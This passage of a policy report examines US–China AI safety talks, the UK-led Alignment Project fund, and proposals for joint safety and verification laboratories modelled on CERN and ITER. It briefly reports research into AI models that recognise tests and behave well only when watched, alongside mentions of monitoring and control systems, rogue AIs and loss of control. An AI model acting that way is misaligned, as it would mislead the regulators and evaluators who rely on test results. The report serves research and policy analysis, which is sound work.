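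Besides a hotline, the Soviet precedent includes a 1971 written agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A hotline also works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

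The dialogue is for exchanging views on AI's "risks and benefits". Testing models before release would be a natural subject, because both governments have some experience of it. China requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, though much of the assessment concerns banned political content. Blablová mentions that the United States has introduced reviews of its most advanced models before release. The two governments could compare how they test for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks without handing over any models, but the announced terms do not oblige either side to test a model or share a result. Even American companies find it difficult to agree on such arrangements. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models but did not conclude it.

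The governments made no promise to slow AI development. On the first day of the September talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Neither government's announcement mentioned chip export controls or distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. The US government accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models.

American officials have also tried to keep the dialogue from becoming an institution. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This rules out, for now, the path Belfield and the MIRI drafters both hope for, in which modest exchanges lead step by step to inspections and limits.

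### The understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

Without a text, it is hard to say what the two leaders agreed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might allow thousands of such drones if an officer had ordered the operation. At the UN that same week, the United States was opposing negotiations on binding rules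 for autonomous weapons, and its diplomats had no written commitment to reconcile with that position.

President Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but firmer understanding at a meeting in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Liao supports the new understanding but thinks that, without defined limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A human would then be involved in every decision without really making any. To prevent this, the governments would have to specify which decisions a person must make and how much time and information that person needs.

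The understanding still has some value. Kerry and colleagues wrote in 2025 that guardrails for military AI depend on the United States and China, because no wider consensus is possible without them. Other governments can also quote a public statement by a senior American official. China could easily strengthen the understanding by publishing its own version.

### Whether chip controls help or hinder cooperation

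One objection to American chip controls is that they make China less willing to cooperate on safety. A government that believes its rival wants to hold it back will suspect that a proposed limit on AI has the same purpose. Xi criticised restrictions on advanced chip exports at the July conference where he presented WAICO, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts a Chinese path of open development with an American one of export controls. This grievance helps China recruit members for WAICO, a rival organisation with no inspection powers.

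Chip export controls are probably not the main reason WAICO exists. SESEC traces it to a governance initiative that China announced in 2023, and Beijing had wanted more influence over international institutions long before then. The evidence is better that China will break off security talks over an unrelated dispute. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

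China has not done the same over chips. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing power on 16 November 2026, and Bessent announced the military understanding four days later. The two governments also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when chip export controls were already strict. The controls have therefore not prevented talks about risk. They may still prevent deeper cooperation, such as letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres, which neither government has tried.

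Supporters of the chip export controls argue that the controls give China a reason to negotiate, because Washington has something Beijing wants. Their main evidence is China's chip shortage. Bessent said China was probably many years behind, and Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power abroad. In the same interview, though, he said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can get with a licence, while they try to build their own supply. If Beijing would rather wait for domestic chips than depend on American ones, offering more H200s will give it little reason to negotiate. Offering more advanced chips might work better, but it would also be a larger concession.

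Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators believed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. These commentators have an obvious reason to say so, and American officials have a reason to credit pressure for the talks, so how the dialogue began does not settle the matter either.

A third argument is that the controls make it easier for the United States to restrain itself. Anthropic has said that any slowdown must preserve America's lead over China, and a country with a larger lead can spend more time on safety without losing it. This argument could help persuade Washington, but an agreement that preserved America's lead would be less attractive to Beijing, which would be promising to stay behind. The Center for AI Safety suggests that when China's ambassador complained at the UN in September about monopoly, he may have meant companies like Anthropic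 as well as the American government.

Nobody has tested whether export controls work as a bargaining tool, because the United States has not publicly offered to ease them in return for safety commitments. It attached no such condition to its H200 approvals. A small trade would test the idea better than further argument. For example, the United States could license a fixed number of better chips for Chinese data centres that let outsiders check what they were training. The AI Overwatch Act would make such an offer harder.

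## The Alignment Project: a shared fund for alignment research

Britain's AI Security Institute, a member of the testing network, runs a fund for alignment research, which none of the five forums outside the UN does. It launched the fund, called the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million from public agencies, companies and foundations. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Setting up the fund required no treaty, and rival AI companies agreed to pay into it. But it has held only one round of grants, and the institute has dropped its plan for another in 2026.

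### Who pays

The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* names the first backers, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, the American foundation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the AI developer Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three private funders joined in February 2026, when the fund grew by £12 million.

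The institute had been looking for more money because it had more good proposals than it could fund. Irving, then its chief scientist, wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short.

The British announcements list amounts for only two donors. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total, and AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. If the total includes those credits, the two companies may be supplying almost 40% of it. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, committed 1 million, probably in Canadian dollars (CIFAR, 2026). Each donor decides how much to give, whereas a treaty like the Montreal Protocol sets each country's share.

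### Choosing topics and projects

The UK AI Security Institute writes the research agenda, *Our priority research areas*. It starts from two problems: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. It divides these into questions for particular disciplines, so that a mathematician or a psychologist who has never worked on AI can find a place to start. Some fields get much more detail than others, which the institute says mainly reflects what its staff and collaborators have worked on. Applicants could also propose other topics, including policy research.

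Most defence research falls outside the Alignment Project. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute has a separate Challenge Fund for subjects such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI, with grants of up to £200,000.

Applicants to the Alignment Project first submitted a short outline. Alignment researchers at the UK AI Security Institute judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and a proposal had to pass on all five. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, with 101 applications shortlisted. The institute's timetable, in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, allowed one week for this stage.

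A member of the institute's staff then helped each shortlisted team improve its plan and budget. A panel that excluded these helpers assessed the final versions, and a selection board made the decisions. About 7% of all applicants succeeded, compared with 59% of those on the shortlist. Of the roughly 740 rejected proposals, about 700 never reached the independent panel because the researchers who wrote the agenda had already turned them down, probably in a hurry.

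Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and would average £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects. Teams can also get computing time and advice. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports its progress. This arrangement is harder for a small nonprofit than for a university.

Recipients own what they produce, but the fund gets a free worldwide licence to use the results and to let others use them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). A multilateral body could use the same clause to give every member a new safety test without buying it. The rules on publication are less clear, since the institute decides any restrictions case by case. For-profit companies may also receive venture capital in exchange for shares, and their investors may want to keep results private.

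### What the grants pay for

One of the best-known recipients is LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build what it calls Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible on goals of its own, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. The system also records where its information comes from and how trustworthy each source is.

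Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, which advises on research direction. The institute says reviewers considered conflicts of interest from the first stage, but it does not explain in its announcement how they handled his. Alignment research has few senior experts, so some advisers to any such fund will want grants from it. A multilateral fund should publish its rule for such cases before it receives applications.

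A German project has more direct value for regulators. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping are studying whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a government could approve it based on results that are a poor guide to how it behaves in use. The ELLIS Institute (2026), where the three work, says the grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years.

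Other projects are more theoretical. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including the effects of designing systems to forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to steer training away from outcomes where the model behaves badly.

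Grantees have only begun to publish. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) examines an extra stage of training meant to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. The paper acknowledges funding from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, so even a clear success would be hard to credit to the British fund alone.

### A shared shortlist under British management

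Applicants use a British government website, and the UK AI Security Institute does not negotiate the terms of its own grants. Each funder may score proposals by its own criteria, and the institute's *How to apply* adds that other funders may set different terms. For example, Amii (2026), a Canadian research institute, reports that four Canadian researchers received their Alignment Project grants through CIFAR's own programme.

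The partners therefore share a shortlist of proposals more than a pool of money. This makes it easy for a government to take part, since it can support its own researchers without sending money abroad or accepting a majority vote. The arrangement is less useful to researchers whose governments do not contribute, because they can apply but need a private donor or another country's government to choose them. Applications came from 42 countries and awards went to eight, although the quality of the proposals may explain much of that difference.

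The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists only three governments among its backers, those of Britain, Canada and Australia. Neither China nor the US government is a backer. Chinese researchers can still apply, because the fund accepts applicants of any nationality whose institutions pass its financial and legal checks. China could in principle join as Canada did and pay for Chinese teams to work on the same questions. It would probably want to help write those questions first, and it might object to a licence that lets Britain pass on the results.

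### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second funding round that summer. By August the fund's website said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected to run other academic grants. *Updates on AISI's work*, which lists the institute's posts up to late October, includes no new round.

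Staff departures are a plausible explanation. In June, Irving and two colleagues from the alignment team, which had run the fund, announced a new nonprofit, now called Resolution and based mainly in Berkeley, California. More of the team planned to join them. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives family reasons for leaving and has only praise for the institute. Neither announcement mentions the second round. But the team had reviewed more than 800 proposals and advised the shortlisted applicants, and it would have been difficult to repeat this without its leaders while supervising 60 projects.

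Money may also have been a problem, since OpenAI's grant covered only the first round. Either way, the decision was up to one agency. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, no single government can quietly let the fund's next round of payments lapse.

### How large the fund is

OpenAI valued its £5.6 million grant at $7.5 million. At that exchange rate, the whole fund is worth about $36 million, which is less than half of what the AI Security Institute spends in a year. The table compares the fund with other grants for AI safety research.

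| Programme | Money | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | About $36 million | 60 projects |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million, including $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs | One nonprofit |
| AI Safety Fund, one set of grants | More than $5 million | 11 grantees |
| Britain's Systemic Safety Grants | At most £4 million, about $5.4 million | 20 projects |

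The figure for the AI Safety Fund comes from *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

Resolution's grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it the funder's largest grant for technical AI safety. It was also arranged much faster. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to announce its awards. The Alignment Project spent much of that time on an open competition, which gave hundreds of people outside the funders' circle a chance to apply.

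All these sums are tiny next to company spending. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million a rounding error. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for the year, equivalent to the whole Alignment Project fund every 26 minutes. Most of that money buys data centres and equipment, and alignment research needs far less. Staff numbers make a fairer comparison, but safety's share is small there too. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large developers.

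Alignment research is also becoming more expensive because researchers increasingly pay for AI systems to help with it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, for example, used paid AI help in running its experiments. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from such automation and hopes to raise at least $1 billion if early results are good. A £1 million grant can still support a small group of theorists for two years, but it would cover little of a project like that. Part of the money would also go back to the companies that sell access to the models.

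### Company money

A company that pays for alignment research has a stake in the findings, and may prefer studies that improve its present training methods to studies that suggest those methods can never be made safe. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant did not influence the selection process and only allowed the institute to fund more proposals that had already passed review.

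The dates support OpenAI's account of the first round, since applications closed in September 2025, five months before the company joined. But in a later round OpenAI would be a donor from the start, and the fund's rules would let it score proposals by its own criteria. Two of the seven advisers also have ties to AI developers. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter was already on OpenAI's board when the fund began, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported.

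Financial pressure may be harder to notice than direct interference. An agency that relies on one company for a fifth of a fund's money has a reason to avoid annoying it, even if the company never asks for anything. Compulsory contributions would reduce this problem, because a developer could not threaten to withdraw them. No government has proposed such a charge for the Alignment Project, and companies that now give voluntarily would probably oppose it.

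Refusing company money would also have a downside, because without OpenAI's grant the fund would have supported fewer researchers outside AI companies. Irving used to think that most useful safety research had to happen inside those companies, but came to believe that their work covers too narrow a range of approaches. OpenAI agrees that outsiders are often at least as well placed to do conceptual and theoretical research.

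Independent researchers also depend on companies for access to the most advanced models. Resolution warns that developers may not share unreleased models with outsiders who lack strong security, and sometimes may not be free to share them at all. A fund can pay for better security but cannot force a company to share its models. A body that also set safety rules could require developers to give approved researchers access, which is one of the better reasons to have one institution both make rules and fund research.

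### Money that may not come again

A single round of grants suits established researchers better than newcomers. The institute wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing, and applicants asked how they could hire anyone in that time. The institute agreed to allow time for recruitment, but the grants do not cover a full four-year PhD. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how quickly funders can spend money, and it does not plan to train beginners itself. Universities could train them if they expected the grants to continue.

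Private donors may make up for some of the missing public money. Resolution raises the possibility of much more philanthropy from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who would become rich if Anthropic went public. That could fund far more research than the Alignment Project has, but the money would still come from the success of the companies whose systems the researchers are checking. It would also be mostly American, and other governments would have no say in how the donors spent it.

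## A joint laboratory for safety and defence research

The Alignment Project pays researchers to work where they already are. A joint laboratory would also give researchers from many countries shared computers, engineers and AI models. Governments have run such laboratories in physics since the 1950s, and several proposals since 2023 have called for one in AI, but nobody has built one. Companies own the best models, American law restricts the chips, and governments fear that joint research will help their rivals. These problems are smallest for research on how to verify agreements, which two rivals could begin without a large laboratory.

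### How CERN's members pay and vote

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, builds machines that no single European country could afford. Twelve governments founded it through the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect in 1954. The treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public, though members may withhold information for security reasons. Each member pays in proportion to its net national income, averaged over three years, and the governing Council can cap any member's share. A member about two years behind on its payments loses its vote.

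CERN says its 25 members owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026. Germany pays 20.4% of this (252 million francs) and Estonia 0.17% (2 million), but each has one vote. The Convention lets two-thirds of the members voting adopt a budget, so the 17 smallest contributors, who together provide 23% of the money, could in theory outvote the other eight.

Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former head of CERN, describes how members dealt with this in the collection of case studies published by Microsoft. They first relied on a tacit understanding that small contributors would not outvote large ones on important financial questions. In 1991 they decided that the finance committee's recommendations also needed the support of members paying 55% of the budget, a threshold they later raised to 70%. With the 2026 budget shares, Germany and Britain could together block a recommendation, but no country could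 block one alone. The United States and China would probably insist on a similar rule in any AI laboratory they paid for.

CERN's members pay their regular contributions in cash, and the laboratory buys equipment through open bidding. To keep governments satisfied, it compares each country's share of the contracts with its share of the budget. A country that pays 10% and wins 8% of the contracts has a "return coefficient" of 0.8, and CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes any country below 1 as poorly balanced. If a company from a well-balanced country makes the lowest bid, the two lowest bidders from poorly balanced countries may match it, provided their bids were within 20% of it. Governments get some of their money back this way, and CERN still pays the lowest price.

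### What went wrong at ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a closer political precedent because the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. According to ITER, the European Union covers 45.6% of construction costs and the other six members cover 9.1% each. Members deliver about nine-tenths of their contributions as finished parts, systems or buildings. Each member's own agency orders these from industry, so governments can spend most of the money at home and their companies learn how to build fusion reactors.

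Splitting the work this way raised costs. According to Llewellyn Smith, members divided some large components between suppliers in different countries, so each supplier had to set up its own production, and this also caused technical problems. Europe agreed to make five sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place, but delivered the first only in October 2024, according to ITER's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline* notes that the total cost is hard to calculate because so much of the contribution is in goods.

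In 2024 ITER's managers postponed the start of operations to 2034, almost a decade later than planned. Experiments with deuterium and tritium, the most important fuel mixture, will not begin until 2039, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. In a presentation of the new schedule, Becoulet blamed late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. Contributions in kind therefore explain only part of the delay, though they probably made late deliveries and quality problems harder to fix, since the central organisation did not control the suppliers' contracts.

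An AI laboratory could repeat the mistake by letting members contribute chips instead of money. If China supplied Huawei processors and the United States supplied Nvidia's, engineers would have to make every experiment run on both. Members would also learn a lot from building the system. ITER's governments wanted this, but AI rivals would fear it. Contributing cash would avoid both problems. Llewellyn Smith expects an AI organisation to start much faster than a physics laboratory because it mainly needs staff and computing power and could use an existing institution's offices and administration.

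ITER has survived political conflict better than CERN. CERN let its agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse in 2024, while Russia remains a full member of ITER. One reason may be that ITER's members depend on each other for parts of the same machine. Such dependence would help an AI laboratory too, but it would also let any member stop the work by withholding its part.

### Three plans for AI

Ho and colleagues proposed the AI Safety Project, based on CERN and ITER, as one of four institutional models in July 2023. It would hire leading researchers and engineers, including some who did not already work on AI safety, and obtain AI models through agreements with developers. It would not have to be intergovernmental. Ho and colleagues expected the British and American governments, AI companies and nonprofits to start it, and other countries to join later so that developers everywhere would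 accept its results. The laboratory would publish its safety findings, but members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

Apart from access to models, Ho and colleagues' main doubt was whether the laboratory would take safety researchers away from the companies building advanced AI, where they can understand the systems better and object sooner if something looks dangerous. They suggested letting researchers hold posts in both places, but did not conclude that the laboratory would be the best way to make progress on safety. They mentioned Britain's planned Foundation Model Taskforce as a possible start, but the taskforce became a national body, now called the AI Security Institute.

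Two months later, Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposed several laboratories instead of one. They would develop safe AI systems that could defend people against "rogue AIs", meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. The laboratories would be independent nonprofits in different democracies, funded mostly by governments. A multilateral umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set their safety rules and perhaps pool computing power and some of the funding. Bengio wanted several laboratories so that if one government turned authoritarian, or one laboratory lost control of a system, the other laboratories would have AI of similar ability.

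Unlike CERN, which has a duty to publish, the laboratories would keep many of their defensive methods secret, because an attacker who read about a defence could plan around it. Bengio would also forbid the laboratories to seek military or economic dominance. The plan would still be risky, because a defensive system would have to be at least as capable as the one it was meant to stop. The laboratories would therefore be building some of the world's most powerful AI, in several places at once.

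Bengio has since founded LawZero, but governments have not created the network or its umbrella organisation. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) still argues for managing the technology as a shared concern of all countries.

The third proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In September 2024, a group that included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Venice and asked governments, companies and philanthropists to create Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. These would pay for independent research and for ways to check other countries' claims about their AI. The group said the funds should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints the recommendations.

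The statement does not say how much each contributor should pay, and no fund is close to the target. The Alignment Project's £27 million would be a third of the total only if the world spent £81 million on AI research and development. The Venice group also wanted an international body that might make market access depend on safety standards, but it did not propose controls on chip sales.

Bengio co-wrote the first of these plans, wrote the second and took part in the third, so the three did not reach the same conclusion independently. But agreement on research topics has spread further. In April 2025 Singapore held a conference with leading AI companies and representatives of 11 countries, including the United States and China, according to Euronews (2025). The conference produced a joint list of research priorities. The updated list, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus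 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), includes estimating the risk of losing control of AI and building secure places to test it. The International AI Safety Report, which Singer and Munga (2026) call the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far, brings together existing research. Neither the list nor the report gives scientists a shared laboratory for new work.

### Access to models and chips

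According to Ho and colleagues, a visiting researcher could take a company's model by copying its weights, training an imitation on its answers, or learning enough about its design and training to build another. Companies have more reason to worry about imitation now that the American government accuses Chinese developers of it. The laboratory could reduce the risk by admitting fewer members, dividing information between teams and reviewing results before publication. But each measure would make it less like CERN, where thousands of visiting physicists share the machines and publish the results.

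The laboratory could begin with models that anyone can download. Researchers could examine their internal workings without a company's permission, and Chinese and American teams could repeat each other's experiments. But a safety method that works on these models may fail on more capable ones, and researchers would still need companies' permission to test it on those.

The laboratory's computing power would depend partly on its budget. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an Nvidia H100, CERN's entire 2026 budget would buy roughly 40,000 to 50,000 chips, depending on the exchange rate, with nothing left for staff or electricity. Those chips would have 3–4% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. They would still make a powerful research cluster, able to perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months if each chip ran at 400 trillion operations a second.

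American export rules would limit where the laboratory could put these chips and who could use them. A cluster of this size would far exceed the November 2026 limit on access by Chinese companies. A site in Singapore, which has hosted much of the scientific diplomacy, would generally need a licence in any case. A laboratory that included China would therefore need the US government's approval to open and probably to keep operating.

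Long-term funding is a problem too. Llewellyn Smith notes that when the United States joins a scientific project without a treaty, its contribution normally depends on money being available each year. A treaty would make funding more secure but take longer to ratify. A private company owned by public institutions, the form used for some European research facilities, would be quicker to set up.

### Which research rivals can share

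*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the risks of doing safety research with a rival. It finds that American and Chinese scientists already work together more than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign author. Universities and governments check partners for military links and sanctions, but these checks do little to identify which parts of AI safety are risky to share.

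One risk is that joint research will make AI more capable everywhere. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, can improve both its safety and its performance. Another risk is that the research will help the rival more, a concern that matters most to the country in the lead. Joint work could also reveal secrets about other technologies. To estimate how much damage an AI-driven cyberattack could do to a country's infrastructure, scientists need to know that infrastructure in detail. Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in shared software.

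Bucknall and colleagues judge four research areas against these risks. The table summarises their reasoning.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposure of secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | Unlikely if they only check existing claims | Avoidable if both sides already know the facts being checked | Chip designs and data-centre security | A backdoor for faking compliance |
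| Shared protocols | Little risk, since they record known methods | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing less sensitive topics | Little direct risk, but states may promote standards that favour them |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, since general tools have many uses | Less likely, since members can see how others use it | Details of national systems it builds on | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
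| Evaluations of models | Mostly indirect, when developers aim for higher scores | Techniques that bring out a model's full abilities | High for cyberattacks and weapons, low for bias | Access to models and testing systems |

Verification suits a joint laboratory because it confirms or refutes a claim the owner of an AI system has already made, whereas an evaluation may discover an ability nobody knew about. A tool that checks how much computing power a training run used does not show anyone how to train a better model. Verification still carries some risk, because inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

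Joint development has an extra benefit for verification, because neither government would trust a device that the other had designed alone. By contrast, each could use its own safety tests at home even if the other rejected them.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. Because they mostly organise existing knowledge, they carry little risk but may add less to safety than new research would. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports one example, the testing institutes' agreement on principles for evaluations, though China was not involved.

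Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of each area and leave the benefits to later research. They don't assess alignment training methods or interpretability as separate areas, although both would be central to a joint laboratory. By their criteria, new training methods would probably be risky to share, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Interpretability research on models that anyone can download should be safer to share, but work on a company's newest model would expose its weights.

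Rivals have a weaker case for sharing infrastructure than for cooperating on verification, which counts against a large joint laboratory. Bucknall and colleagues do see one use for an international research cluster. Members could test verification tools on the shared machines and gain some assurance that nobody was misusing the cluster. A small cluster for this purpose would be much easier to justify than a CERN for AI alignment.

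### Defence research

Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that there is too little public-interest research on how adversaries might misuse AI in cyberspace, and that countries lack a shared understanding of it. But all four risks of working with a rival are high for an AI system that finds security flaws. Attackers can use the same system, so the country with more skilled hackers might gain more from any improvement. Tests on real power grids would reveal the grids' weaknesses. Even a repair can reveal the flaw it fixes, so members would need time to install it before anyone published the details. Allies could share such a system under strict rules, but the United States and China would take a considerable risk by doing so.

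The laboratory's researchers could more safely work on the monitors that watch AI systems for signs of an attack. Bucknall and colleagues think that evaluating monitoring and control systems avoids some of the risks of evaluating the models themselves. The researchers could use invented networks in place of real ones, then let each country adapt the monitor privately. Tests on invented networks would be less realistic, but no government would have to describe its own grid to a rival.

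Biosecurity has a similar division between subjects that would suit open international research and those that would not, such as a collection of dangerous biological designs. To test whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, experts have to write difficult questions with correct answers, which could guide an attacker. Bucknall and colleagues point to early work on secure testing environments that keep such data private. Methods for spotting an outbreak in hospital records or sewage would be good subjects for open research because they reveal much less about how to cause one, and every country gains when another detects an epidemic early.

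Bengio's argument for secrecy is strongest for defences that an attacker could study and avoid. But a defence that many governments use will be hard to keep secret, and Bengio expects some of the methods to reach all countries. Verification tools must be open to inspection by both sides. One laboratory could hardly keep its defences secret and its verification tools open with the same members. It would make more sense for allies to do the secret work in a closed network and for rivals to share a separate, open project on verification.

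Rivals have occasionally shared protective technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. The closest AI equivalent would be a safety method that a developer could explain without sharing a model or its training process.

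### A joint verification experiment

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Their governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it, and they disagreed about how to measure the tests. The experiment let each side try its own methods, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Bucknall and colleagues credit such projects with helping arms control, though better relations between the two governments at the end of the Cold War must have helped too.

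The scientists in 1988 needed only to measure an explosion's force, so neither side had to explain how its bombs worked. An AI experiment could be equally narrow. American and Chinese engineers could install agreed monitoring devices on a test cluster in a third country. One team would run declared tasks and try to hide a forbidden training run among them, while the other tried to detect it. The teams would then swap roles. Unlike the scientists, the engineers would have no agreed limit to check, but they could use one from a draft treaty.

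The cluster could be small. With 760 H100s, it would stay at about the level where the November 2026 rule starts to require a licence for access by Chinese companies, though the chips might need one for other reasons. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, in 38 days it could complete the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI's draft treaty would ban. The chips would cost about $24 million at 2025 prices, two-thirds of the value of the Alignment Project. Washington and Beijing could easily afford this, but they would have to agree on who could open the machines.
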